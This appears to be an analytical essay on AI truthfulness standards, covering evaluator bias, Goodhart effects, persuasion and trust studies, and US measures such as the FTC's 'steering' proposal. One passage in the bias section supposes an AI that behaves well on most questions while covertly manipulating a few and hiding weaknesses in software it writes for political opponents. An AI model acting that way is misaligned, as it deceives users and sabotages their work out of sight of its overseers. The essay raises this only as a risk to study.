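An article on the Welsh government's commitment to outlaw lying in politics used a politician's claim as an example of a direct lie. The politician had said that a policy would entitle illegal immigrants to £1,600 a month. One commenter objected that the claim was misleading but true, because some of the people entitled to the money would be illegal immigrants. If the commenter was right, someone trying to illustrate a plain falsehood chose a misleading truth instead.

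### Training for the evaluator's approval

The critic who made the chess comparison also objects, more basically, that no evaluator can measure truthfulness. An evaluator can only compare a statement with its own best judgement, so it measures credibility, by which the critic means how rarely a system says things the evaluator considers egregiously untrue. Developers need to pass the evaluation, so they will train their systems to be credible. This also makes the systems more truthful when the evaluator is right, but it rewards them for repeating the evaluator's mistakes.

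This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people try to score well on it. For example, Evans and colleagues note that if evaluators divide the number of falsehoods by the number of claims, a chatbot can improve its score by adding many obvious truths. They suggest combining several measures, which would make that trick harder but would not correct errors that the evaluator makes on every measure.

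The critic expects the worst errors on "cherished illusions", falsehoods that nearly everyone believes and badly wants to be true. If 95% of people could hardly bear to consider that some belief was wrong, a company whose chatbot correctly rejected it would face an outcry and would probably retrain the system. A chatbot that accepted the illusion but answered related questions truthfully would contradict itself and so expose the illusion. If evaluators insisted on consistency, it would have to adopt further falsehoods to support the first. Companies might yield to public pressure even without a standard, but a standard would also certify the popular answer as reliable. Its allowance for caveats would still let a braver company's chatbot state the truth as a minority view.

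Even an evaluator with perfectly accurate scores can push developers in the wrong direction if penalties rise steeply with severity. The critic gives an example with two kinds of error that do the same expected harm. One is large but easy to notice, such as saying that the United States has three billion people. The other is smaller but more likely to deceive, such as saying that it has 370 million. A developer has a fixed ability to prevent errors, so halving the chance of one kind doubles the chance of the other, and the penalty for the large error is four times as high. If each error starts with the same small probability p, the results are:

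- With equal chances, the expected penalty is 4p + p = 5p and the expected harm is p + p = 2p.
- With half as many large errors and twice as many small ones, the expected penalty is 2p + 2p = 4p and the expected harm is 0.5p + 2p = 2.5p.

The developer cuts its penalties by a fifth by doing 25% more harm. The critic admits that this exact situation is unlikely. Developers may also find ways to reduce both errors at once. But the example shows a drawback of concentrating on severe falsehoods, which was meant to keep the standard away from opinion.

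One of the critic's remedies is to tell people plainly what the standard does not cover, starting by calling the systems "credible" instead of "truthful". Users could also try certified systems that mislead them in harmless ways, to learn from experience what a certificate doesn't rule out. Another reader accepted most of the critique but asked whether a narrow standard might still be useful for systems too weak to manipulate people subtly. It might, since much of the critique assumes a system that has the skill to mislead people without plain falsehoods and a reason to do so. But it would be hard to know when a system had become skilled enough for the certificate to do more harm than good.

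### How much bias is too much

Evans, who would measure capture by the percentage of answers that bias makes wrong, points out that critics of fact-checkers usually cite particular mistakes, and that any institution makes some. He would ask how an evaluator performs over all statements, including the easy ones, and whether the alternatives do better. The many uncontroversial questions he expects include some about people's own affairs, such as whether a doctor has experience in some specialism or whether they would regret renting a certain flat. Only an extremely biased evaluator would distort those answers. When he wrote, AI systems were getting many uncontroversial questions wrong, so a standard could do a lot of good without touching politics. (They make fewer such mistakes now, which leaves less to gain.)

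A simple formula expresses the argument:

share of answers wrong through bias = share of questions that are contested × rate of error from bias on those questions

The table applies it to one invented evaluator that gets 30% of contested questions wrong because of its politics.

| What we count | Share contested | Error from bias on contested questions | Wrong through bias overall |
|---|---|---|---|
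| Everything users ask | 2% | 30% | 0.6% |
| Complaints that reach the adjudicator | 60% | 30% | 18% |

Suppose the standard also reduces ordinary errors on uncontested questions from 4% to 2%. In every hundred answers, users then gain almost two correct ones and lose 0.6 to bias, so Evans could fairly call the standard a success. But nearly one in five of the adjudicator's rulings is politically distorted, so an objector who reads them could also fairly call it a Ministry of Truth without disputing any of the numbers. The calculation also counts all answers equally, although the biased errors favour one side and concern subjects such as elections, where a few errors can matter a great deal.

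The rate of error from bias is the hardest figure to find, because measuring it requires correct answers to contested questions, and people disagree about those answers. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues described left-leaning reward models in 2024, but they measured which way the scores leaned, and a score can favour one party's claim and still be accurate. Tests with mirror-image claims would reveal unequal treatment, but not which verdicts were wrong.

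Evans adds that users can ask an AI system whether a question is controversial, what the best opposing argument is, or how it would bet on a concrete version of the question. He concedes that the system may not be clever enough to answer well and that the same political bias may affect what it says.

A low percentage would not reassure the participant who feared that a system trained on biased verdicts would no longer be trying to tell the truth, because the number of wrong answers so far would be a poor guide to the danger. Such a system might be trying to advance a political agenda. It could then behave well on most questions and manipulate the few that matter, for example by hiding weaknesses in software it writes for its opponents. Or it might still be trying to tell the truth, but have reached the biased verdicts through strange assumptions or a strange way of reasoning, which could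 also produce errors on subjects unrelated to politics.

A system could instead learn that the evaluator wants a certain answer on minimum wages, give that answer, and reason normally about everything else, just as people hold political opinions for bad reasons and remain good chemists. If a slight lean were enough to corrupt a whole system, we might expect to see the effects already. Fulay and colleagues also found a left lean in reward models trained on ordinary human preferences, and chatbots trained on such preferences are useful for chemistry and programming. But this is weak evidence, because a system that manipulated only a few important answers would look useful too.

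### Experiments that could settle these disputes

None of the studies of fact-checkers compared people chosen for their opposing politics, and answering the scope question requires that comparison. Researchers could recruit evaluators from left and right and give them the same written rules and a large set of chatbot statements, including mirror-image claims on each disputed subject. The evaluators would mark each statement as a severe falsehood, an acceptable statement or a question to leave open. The narrow standard would pass if both groups identified almost the same severe falsehoods and left the same questions open. If they agreed about the shape of the Earth but not about which economic or medical questions were open, the objectors would be right that somebody has to take a side.

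An experiment with users could test whether the standard would merely change the method of deception. One group would talk to a chatbot that could say anything to persuade them of a false conclusion. A second group would talk to a chatbot with the same goal that could not state negligent falsehoods, and a third would use that second chatbot after learning to ask follow-up questions. If the first two groups ended up with equally many false beliefs, the critic would be right that a ban on falsehoods just shifts the harm to other forms of deception. If only the third group did much better, that would mean amplification works but users have to be taught it.

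The dispute over slightly biased evaluators is about training, so researchers could test it without involving a government. They would train copies of one model on verdicts that differed only in how far they favoured one side on a few political subjects. They would then examine the copies' medical answers, computer code and treatment of users from each party. If the damage stayed within the political subjects and grew in proportion to the bias, Evans's percentage would be a sensible measure of capture. If a small bias caused errors or sabotage elsewhere, even an evaluator with a very low percentage could be dangerous.

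## Whether it matters that only AI speech is restricted

Even a badly biased evaluator would rule only on what AI systems say. Evans and colleagues give this as one reason to accept stricter rules for machines than for people. They call the downside of an unreliable or captured evaluator "more limited" for AI, because people could still say what they like and society could still consider new ideas. An economist who expects a higher minimum wage to reduce employment could still publish her research and defend her view on television, whatever chatbots were allowed to say.

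The same paper predicts that AI will produce a growing share of the world's meaningful communication, "perhaps even a majority". That makes the first claim harder to defend. Suppose a shopkeeper reads ten things about minimum wages in a year, and each has an independent 10% chance of containing the argument about job losses. She has a 65% chance of seeing it at least once. If an evaluator removes the argument from AI systems but leaves economists as free to make it as before, her chance falls to 61% if AI wrote one of the ten, and to 19% if AI wrote eight.

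The two claims are compatible if the first describes a world in which AI produces only a small part of what people read. Elsewhere, Evans and colleagues say only that the harm "might be limited", and they warn that poorly chosen standards could gradually ossify human beliefs without restricting human speech. They also think the core of the first standards could last for decades, like a constitution. A standard that people accept because it can do little harm now could therefore still be in force when AI produces much more of what they read and the harm could be great.

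Free human speech also helps because AI systems can report what people say. If an economist predicts job losses, a chatbot could say so under a narrow standard, because the report is true whoever is right about wages. An evaluator could prevent this only by penalising accurate reports. However, a cautious developer might still train the chatbot not to mention the economist.

### How many people get their facts from AI

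AI is still a minor source of news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that 1% call AI their main source. The figures come from a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for the Reuters Institute's annual news report (2026). Use is higher in the youngest age group (17%) than in the oldest (5%). Most of the growth came from outside the richest English-speaking countries, and use for news is not rising in the United Kingdom or the United States (Press Gazette, 2026).

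Many more people ask AI factual questions. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, cite a count of more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users, most of whose messages ask for information or practical guidance. Other people see AI answers without opening a chatbot. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran 11,372 Google searches in each of seven countries' settings and found AI answers for 51% of health queries and 56% of general knowledge queries, but only 1% of queries about Covid. Searches phrased as questions produced an AI answer about half the time.

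Some people read only the AI's answer. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked about this, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through to the original source. That is a little under half of those who used chatbots for news, if they described their habits accurately. These figures don't measure AI's share of communication, but they suggest that a rule on AI speech would currently affect how people look up facts much more than how they follow the news.

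### When only one side has AI advocates

People who remain free to make an argument may still be less persuasive than an AI system arguing the other side. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The AI systems changed opinions more than any group of human persuaders did.

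| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Its main advantage seems to be volume, since it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the restriction. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI increased donations by about 21 pence per person, and canvassers increased them by about 7 pence.

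If an evaluator penalised chatbots for predicting job losses but let them deny that any would occur, one side of the debate would have these advocates and the other would have to rely on people. The allowance for caveats would reduce the imbalance without removing it. Li and Aral found that highlighting how certain an AI system was about parts of its answer made people trust the answer less, so a side that always had to express doubt would probably persuade fewer people. (The companies that build AI could tilt debates in the same way, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, by deciding which positions their models will argue for.)

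However, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, when its lead over human persuaders was 1.5 points. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but the study did not test that. Participants had also agreed to take part in paid research, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes in the first experiment, which is more attention than most voters would give a political chatbot.

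### Drafting and vouching

Restrictions on AI can also affect what people write themselves. According to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), hundreds of millions of people use AI to draft and refine text, and AI-assisted writing is already common in politics and law. *Reactive Writers* (2026) uses 1,290 writing sessions to examine how an assistant's suggestions influence what people write. One assistant made positive suggestions, many about global connectivity, while another made critical ones about addiction, bullying and loneliness. The topics each assistant favoured became more common in the essays people wrote with it, though the match was imperfect.

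A truthfulness standard would therefore need a rule for deciding who is speaking. If the shopkeeper asks a chatbot to draft a letter to her member of parliament about job losses, she will sign it, and the claim is arguably hers. An evaluator that penalises the chatbot for the draft restricts her speech in practice, since she may not have the time or skill to write the letter alone. But if drafts were exempt, dishonest companies could have AI write thousands of false product reviews and pay people to post them.

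Evans and colleagues describe a more direct route, in which people might have to get their AI assistants to make affidavits affirming everything they say. This could happen without a law requiring it. Once certified assistants were cheap and common, a careful landlord might ask for an affidavit with each rental application. Honest applicants would gladly supply one, so those who refused would look as if they had something to hide. If the practice spread to political speech, the economist could still predict job losses, but her assistant would decline to confirm the prediction, and her audience might doubt it as a result. Evans and colleagues call the possibility of such spillovers "highly concerning" and suggest barriers against unintended restrictions on human speech. For example, a legislature could forbid employers and courts from holding a missing affidavit against anyone.

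People already ask AI to judge what other people say. Among those who use chatbots for news, 33% told the Reuters Institute that they ask chatbots how reliable a news source is. This use ranks highly in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is low. It differs from an affidavit because the reader asks for the judgment and the speaker has no part in it. But a captured evaluator could damage a newspaper it had no power to censor by making chatbots call the paper unreliable.

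### Feedback between AI systems and their users

Opinions may also pass back and forth between people and AI through training. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes a loop in which a model learns opinions from its users, repeats the opinions to them, and later learns from them again. Users take the model's answers as independent evidence, although the answers partly reflect their own views, so they count those views twice.

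In their mathematical model, one AI system and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number from imprecise measurements. The AI trusts each person to the degree λ₁, and each person trusts the AI to the degree λ₂. A value of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own, and 0.1 means treating it as ten times less precise than it claims to be. The group settles permanently on a wrong answer if

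(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

and otherwise finds the right one. With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to lock in an error.

An official standard could make this better or worse. Suppose 100 people each trust the AI at a level of 0.04, and it trusts each of them at 0.2. Multiplying the number of people by the two trust levels gives 0.8, so they find the truth. If certificates double people's trust in the AI, the product rises to 1.6 and they lock in an error. If the standard also leads developers to rely more on outside evidence and less on users' opinions, halving the AI's trust in each person (λ₁), the product returns to 0.8. The model does not cover a captured evaluator, which would introduce its own error into the loop.

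The evidence that such a loop exists is mixed. Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people with a small language model and had them repeatedly consult an AI authority that summarised their opinions. On all four topics, their opinions gathered near one end of the scale. But unlike real people, the simulated people had no new facts to learn from.

The researchers also studied a year of real conversations between 167,062 users and older versions of ChatGPT. They found that the trend in the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages turned downward at each of the three model updates they could examine. Over the whole year, however, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. A separate analysis of the heaviest users found declines after updates on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues consider this early-stage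 evidence and are not certain why the drops occurred.

### Whether certificates make people trust AI

The argument that a captured standard is worse than none depends on people believing certified systems more than uncertified ones. Experiments give this limited support. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals of approval generally had no effect on trust in AI, but increased it among people who trusted the institution that issued them. If the same holds for political answers, a government's certificate would mostly persuade people who already trust the government. Fewer people would then accept a party line than objectors fear, though political divisions could deepen.

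In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through a financial adviser. They told some participants that a reliable agency had certified their automated adviser, and others that a mathematical proof had verified it. Neither statement had much effect on trust. Learning whether the investment had succeeded affected trust far more, but someone who asks a chatbot about unemployment rarely gets such clear feedback. Other experiments have found that labels increase trust in AI, so the effect of certification remains uncertain.

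Signs of reliability can increase trust even when they guarantee nothing. Li and Aral showed 4,927 American adults answers to nine questions on public affairs. Reference links made people trust AI answers more, and invented or broken links increased trust as much as real ones. A captured evaluator's certificate might have the same effect. But the links made a significant difference on only three subjects: inflation, civilian oversight of the police and whether AI will replace jobs. They made no significant difference on gun control, immigration, taxes or vaccines, where people may already have had firm opinions.

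People may also stop trusting a label that is visibly wrong. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, found that users' trust was fragile when images were mislabelled. An evaluator could therefore lose its influence by certifying obvious falsehoods, but might keep it if the falsehoods were subtle.

### The cost of having no standard

The people a bad standard would mislead also hear falsehoods that nobody penalises. Evans and colleagues think that without a deliberate effort, many countries could end up with minimal standards, where it is normal to buy AI systems that put their owners' goals ahead of the truth. Companies that value their reputations might do better, but the worst offenders may care least about reputation and cause most of the damage.

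One of the online critics expected people to learn quickly that uncertified systems talk nonsense, but the experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest otherwise. Participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned to distrust the assistant that was always wrong, which persuaded them only 21% of the time, compared with 67% for the one that was always right. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

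The earlier comparison between two chatbots assumed that users would believe only 30% of what the uncertified one told them. If they believe 48% of its 20 wrong answers, they end up with 9.6 false beliefs. A certified chatbot with 10 wrong answers would match that only if people believed 96% of them. The comparison is rough, because the assistants in the experiment were trying to persuade people and the questions were not political. But a certificate can add less trust when people already trust uncertified AI.

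Other studies suggest that users are poor at detecting false answers. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants rated the accuracy of chatbot answers on gardening, mathematics and medicine, giving correct answers an average of 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that people who trusted a chatbot more did worse when it was wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Telling people that a machine is speaking would not be enough either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), nearly 95% of participants who saw an authorship label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change the messages' effect on opinions.

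These findings support a standard against plain falsehoods, but they also mean a captured standard would be more dangerous, because users would be no better at noticing the evaluator's mistakes than a chatbot's. Errors are easier to correct without a standard, since a rival chatbot can state the correction as plain fact, whereas a captured standard that still allows caveats would make every chatbot present it as a doubtful minority view. This advantage depends on rival systems giving the right answer, and in the tests described earlier they often made the same mistakes.

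## United States rules on accurate AI output, 2025 to 2026

The United States has no public body that certifies chatbots as truthful or rules on disputed answers. Since July 2025, however, President Donald Trump's administration has included accuracy in the terms on which federal agencies buy AI, and has proposed using the law against deceiving consumers for a similar purpose. These measures are a useful test of the Ministry of Truth objection because they show how one government has used the word "truthful". The test is unfair in one respect, since officials did not design the measures around the safeguards that Evans and colleagues recommend.

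### Truth-seeking as a condition of sale

On 23 July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". ("Woke" is a mostly hostile word for left-wing attitudes to race, sex and gender.) Under the order, agencies may buy only large language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer requests for facts or analysis truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgements or can easily see them.

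Taken alone, the truth-seeking principle is close to what Evans and colleagues want, including its allowance for uncertainty, but the examples in the order are not all factual errors. In one, an AI model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers when it drew them, which people of any politics can recognise as a factual error. In another, a model said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Many people would find this absurd, but it is a moral opinion that no evidence could prove false.

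The order also lists ideas that the administration considers objectionable: "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". Some of these involve factual questions. For instance, psychologists still argue about how far unconscious bias affects behaviour, and a model that summarised their research would be following the truth-seeking principle. An official who had read the list might still see the summary as ideology. A truthfulness standard would have the same problem if it labelled the belief that minimum wages reduce employment a dogma and then required evaluators to be neutral about it.

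The White House's budget office, the Office of Management and Budget, issued guidance on the order on 11 December 2025. At a minimum, vendors must give the agency:

- a policy on acceptable use;
- a model card or similar document, which summarises how the developer built the system, how it performed in tests and where it is unreliable;
- guidance for the people who will use it;
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

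Agencies can ask for more, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a user types anything) or the results of tests for political bias. The guidance discourages them from demanding secrets such as a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

A vendor must comply to be eligible for a contract and to be paid. If a vendor breaks the principles and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

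Under this arrangement, agencies mostly avoid judging particular statements, because they can approve a model by reading documents. The exception is the reporting channel. If an employee complains about an answer on systemic racism, someone in the agency has to decide whether the answer was ideological or just unwelcome.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, three American groups that campaign for free expression and digital rights, strongly oppose federal accuracy rules. They nonetheless concede in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that the order may well be lawful for models the government buys, since a government can generally choose what speech it adopts as its own. They object to using similar ideas against products that everyone else buys.

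### How the FTC says a steered chatbot deceives its users

Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed the same day the budget office issued its guidance, mainly aims to discourage states from writing their own AI laws. It also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection and competition agency, to explain how the law on deception applies to state rules that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC (2026) announced its answer on 1 July 2026, after a 2–0 vote. The Commission has five seats, but Trump had dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025.

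The document is the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a proposal that it opened to public comment until 31 July. It relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's decisions. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), a close account of the nine-page text, the FTC applies that test to AI roughly as follows:

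1. AI companies have spent years telling people, openly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best and most accurate output that technology and resources allow. The FTC quotes advertising for Claude, ChatGPT and Grok.
2. People believe this and rely on it for homework, medical questions and financial advice.
3. A company that secretly trains its system to put some other aim ahead of accuracy is therefore selling something different from what it promised.
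4. The difference matters to users, so the company has deceived them, whatever its motive.

The evidence for the second step is thin. The FTC says people accept AI answers without further checking over 90% of the time, a figure it took from a *Forbes* column about research by Anthropic, which makes Claude. Even if the figure is right, it measures how much people rely on chatbots, not whether they expect a chatbot to be free of its maker's values. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out that the FTC offers no survey or complaint data on that question.

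The FTC calls the conduct it objects to "steering". Its leading example is a developer that trains a model to correct what the developer regards as "historical injustices" in the facts. National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026) adds other aims that could count, including avoiding controversial topics and limiting the company's legal exposure. Steering does not include ordinary hallucinations, which result from a model's technical limits. It also does not include measures against cyberattacks or against material that the First Amendment clearly does not protect, such as child pornography.

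A company can defend itself by disclosing what it is doing, but the disclosure has to "dispel the notion that the system is designed to give the best answer possible". It must be more prominent and persistent the further the system departs from what people would expect. A line in the terms of service is not enough, and neither is a notice that appears once and is afterwards found only in the fine print.

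A policy statement creates no new legal duties. *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), a client note from the law firm BCLP, describes such statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance and calls it curious that the FTC asked for public comment on one. The statement's main effect would be to show companies what the FTC might sue them for.

### The attack on Colorado's law

The first target was a 2024 Colorado law meant to protect people from discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as whom to hire. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, challenged the law in federal court on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later. The court then temporarily barred Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the law. In May the state legislature replaced it with a version that gives people information and rights when automated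 systems make decisions about them. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

The FTC argues that a ban on "algorithmic discrimination" can push a company to distort accurate outputs so that different groups get similar results. A company that did this quietly while advertising its accuracy would be deceiving customers, and Colorado law could not excuse it, because federal law overrides conflicting state law. In a footnote, the FTC acknowledges that Colorado had "materially revised" the law but says the new version raises many of the same concerns. Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) reads the passage about unequal results as a description of the original law. If so, part of the FTC's criticism concerns rules Colorado had already dropped.

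A rule against discrimination can make an AI system more or less accurate, depending on the case. Suppose a bank's system predicts that 20% of borrowers from one district will default. If only 10% do, correcting the prediction makes the system both fairer and more accurate. If 20% do default and the bank lowers the prediction to 10% to equalise approvals, it makes the system less accurate. The FTC's theory fits only the second correction, yet a company worried about Colorado's law might make either. The National Consumer Law Center raises this objection in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, which accuses the FTC of falsely assuming, contrary to more than a decade of research, that any attempt to reduce bias makes a system less accurate.

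Repayment records can settle at least the argument about the bank, which is more like the complaint about the hat than the one about minimum wages.

The claim that federal law overrides Colorado's is weaker. EPIC, a privacy research group, argues in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that obeying a state consumer protection law is not deceptive and that breaking one is more likely to be. It adds that only Congress can displace state AI laws, and that Congress has repeatedly failed to pass a ban on them. The FTC's disclosure defence also weakens the claim. If a company can satisfy the FTC by telling customers that it adjusts its outputs to comply with Colorado's law, it can obey both governments, so the two laws do not conflict. To show a conflict, the FTC would need to find a state law that forbids that disclosure. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF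 say that the FTC has not identified any state law that requires deception.

### Policing secret aims or policing truth

The FTC received more than 300 comments on its proposal. Most were critical, and the critics came from across the political spectrum, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*. The Washington Legal Foundation, which usually defends businesses against regulation, joined civil liberties groups in opposing the proposal. In its *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026), one of the foundation's lawyers warns against turning the Federal Trade Commission into the "Federal Truth Commission".

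Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF give the most detailed version of this argument. They deny that an AI system starts out accurate and is then steered by its developer. A newly trained language model imitates patterns in text and has little practical use. Developers have to teach it to hold a conversation, answer questions and prefer some answers over others, and each step involves human judgement. A single statement can be true or false, but they argue that calling a whole model accurate makes no more sense than calling a search engine's ranking accurate.

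They also ask readers to imagine the same policy applied to newspapers. Newspapers say they try to report the truth, and readers rely on this. If a federal agency decided that a newspaper had put ideology first, and told it to change its editing or print a permanent warning, nobody would call that ordinary consumer protection. A later Commission could use the same power to punish what chatbots say about climate science, vaccines or American history. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) conclude more briefly, for the public, in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth.

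The FTC's best answer is that it would judge whether the company was honest about its product, not whether the product's statements were true. Suppose the hat chatbot's developer advertises impartial advice, but an internal memo tells engineers to make it recommend the most expensive hat. The FTC can compare the memo with the advertisement without testing any hats. It could do the same if a memo told engineers to make the chatbot deny that minimum wages reduce employment, although the company's own researchers believed they do. The company would have deceived its users even if the researchers were wrong.

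Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’* (2026) reports a similar reading of the proposal, that it concerns what companies promise and not every answer a chatbot gives. Bilal Sayyed of the policy group TechFreedom partly agrees. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), he accepts that people who use AI for important decisions deserve to know if a company has designed it to pursue aims materially different from those they would expect. He thinks several parts of the proposal rest on sound principles but others depart significantly from the FTC's usual analysis.

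The answer fails when no memo reveals the company's intent. Suppose a company changes its chatbot's answer on minimum wages after economists complain that the old one overstated the evidence. The company believes the new answer is more accurate, but a rival accuses it of steering. The FTC cannot decide who is right without judging which answer was better. The law firm ZwillGen quotes the FTC as objecting to companies that intentionally produce "a worse output in service of another objective", a standard that requires someone to define "worse". PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* adds that a chatbot's answers vary even when the question stays the same, and that the FTC has offered no way to tell accidental errors from deliberate steering.

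The FTC could remove much of this difficulty by promising to act only where a company's own records show that it believed another answer was more accurate. That would turn the proposal into a rule about honesty. But a company that kept no records, or came to believe its own distortions, would escape the rule, a problem Evans and colleagues foresaw when they rejected intention as a test.

A rule about deliberate steering also misses falsehoods that the developer did not intend. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a foreign policy think tank, agrees that the integrity of AI systems is a consumer protection issue but argues that the FTC has overlooked a significant source of the problem. Leah Siskind, who works on AI at FDD, told CyberScoop that authoritarian governments deliberately plant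 propaganda in the data used to train models. A chatbot that repeats this propaganda misleads its users even though its developer did not steer it.

The main comment in favour came from America First Legal, a conservative group founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller. CyberScoop quotes it as urging the FTC to adopt the policy "in full". The group argues that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models present liberal values as neutral, which a reasonable consumer would not expect from the companies' advertising. This complaint is fair if the companies did it on purpose, but a left-leaning answer is poor evidence of intent, since Fulay and colleagues found a similar lean in models that learned only from ordinary human preferences. To decide that a position is liberal instead of neutral, the FTC would also need its own standard of neutrality, which is what the critics fear.

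The FTC's earlier AI cases did not raise this problem because each concerned a specific promise that someone could test. The agency acted against one company for overstating the accuracy of a tool that detects AI writing, and against another, DoNotPay, for claiming that its chatbot could replace a lawyer. David Inserra and two colleagues at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the FTC that it was now trying to judge a model's accuracy as it would judge the medical claims of a dietary supplement, and called the comparison absurd. The comparison is quite good for a chatbot's statements about supplements, but it gets worse as the subject becomes more political.

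Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF suggest disclosures that would not require anyone to rule on accuracy, such as publishing a chatbot's system prompt. In a 2026 study they cite, 89% of participants supported some openness about these prompts. Users could read an instruction such as "avoid discussing unemployment" and decide for themselves whether it was ideological. But developers can also shape a model's opinions in training, which the prompt would not reveal.

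### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

Andrew Bailey, the Republican attorney general of Missouri, had already tried a similar theory in July 2025. He wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, complaining that chatbots asked to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism had placed Trump last. Bailey considered this plainly wrong, citing among other things Trump's decision to move the American embassy in Israel to Jerusalem. He suggested that the companies might be breaking the state's consumer protection law by presenting biased answers as neutral fact, and demanded internal records on the design of their systems. Microsoft received a letter although its chatbot had reportedly declined to give a ranking.

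No measurement can settle such a ranking, because people disagree about what should count. One person may give most weight to policy towards Israel, another to how a president spoke about extremists at home. A narrow truthfulness standard could still apply to how a chatbot presents the ranking. A chatbot that stated the order as plain fact might be overconfident, while one that explained its criteria and mentioned the disagreement would comply. But the same standard would also apply to a chatbot that confidently placed Trump first, and Bailey did not object to confident rankings in general.

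Bailey brought no lawsuit over the rankings before he left in September 2025 to become co-deputy director of the FBI, so the episode is weak evidence about what courts would allow. It does show that an official can apply pressure with only an ordinary consumer law and the power to demand documents. Bailey had no truthfulness standard, panel or procedure for interpreting statements, so refusing to create a Ministry of Truth would not have prevented his letters. A written standard that exempted qualified opinion might even have given the companies a better reply.

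### The authors' safeguards compared with the federal measures

Evans and colleagues expected a good standard to focus on severe falsehoods, tolerate opinions stated with caveats, rely on published evidence, allow mistakes to be corrected and divide power between evaluators. The two federal measures meet these conditions unevenly.

| Safeguard | Federal purchasing rules | FTC proposal |
|---|---|---|
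| Concentrate on severe falsehoods | No threshold for severity | No threshold for severity; honest errors are exempt, however bad |
| Allow caveated opinion | Partly: models should admit uncertainty, and users may ask for ideological judgements | Partly: a company may pursue other aims behind a prominent disclosure |
| Publish evidence and reasons | Vendors supply evidence to the agency; the order does not require published verdicts | Formal complaints and orders are normally public |
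| Allow appeal and correction | Time to fix a breach, then the usual procedures for contract disputes | Courts can review an FTC order |
| Separate the evaluators | Each agency judges its own contracts under shared White House guidance | The FTC investigates and brings charges; courts can overrule it |

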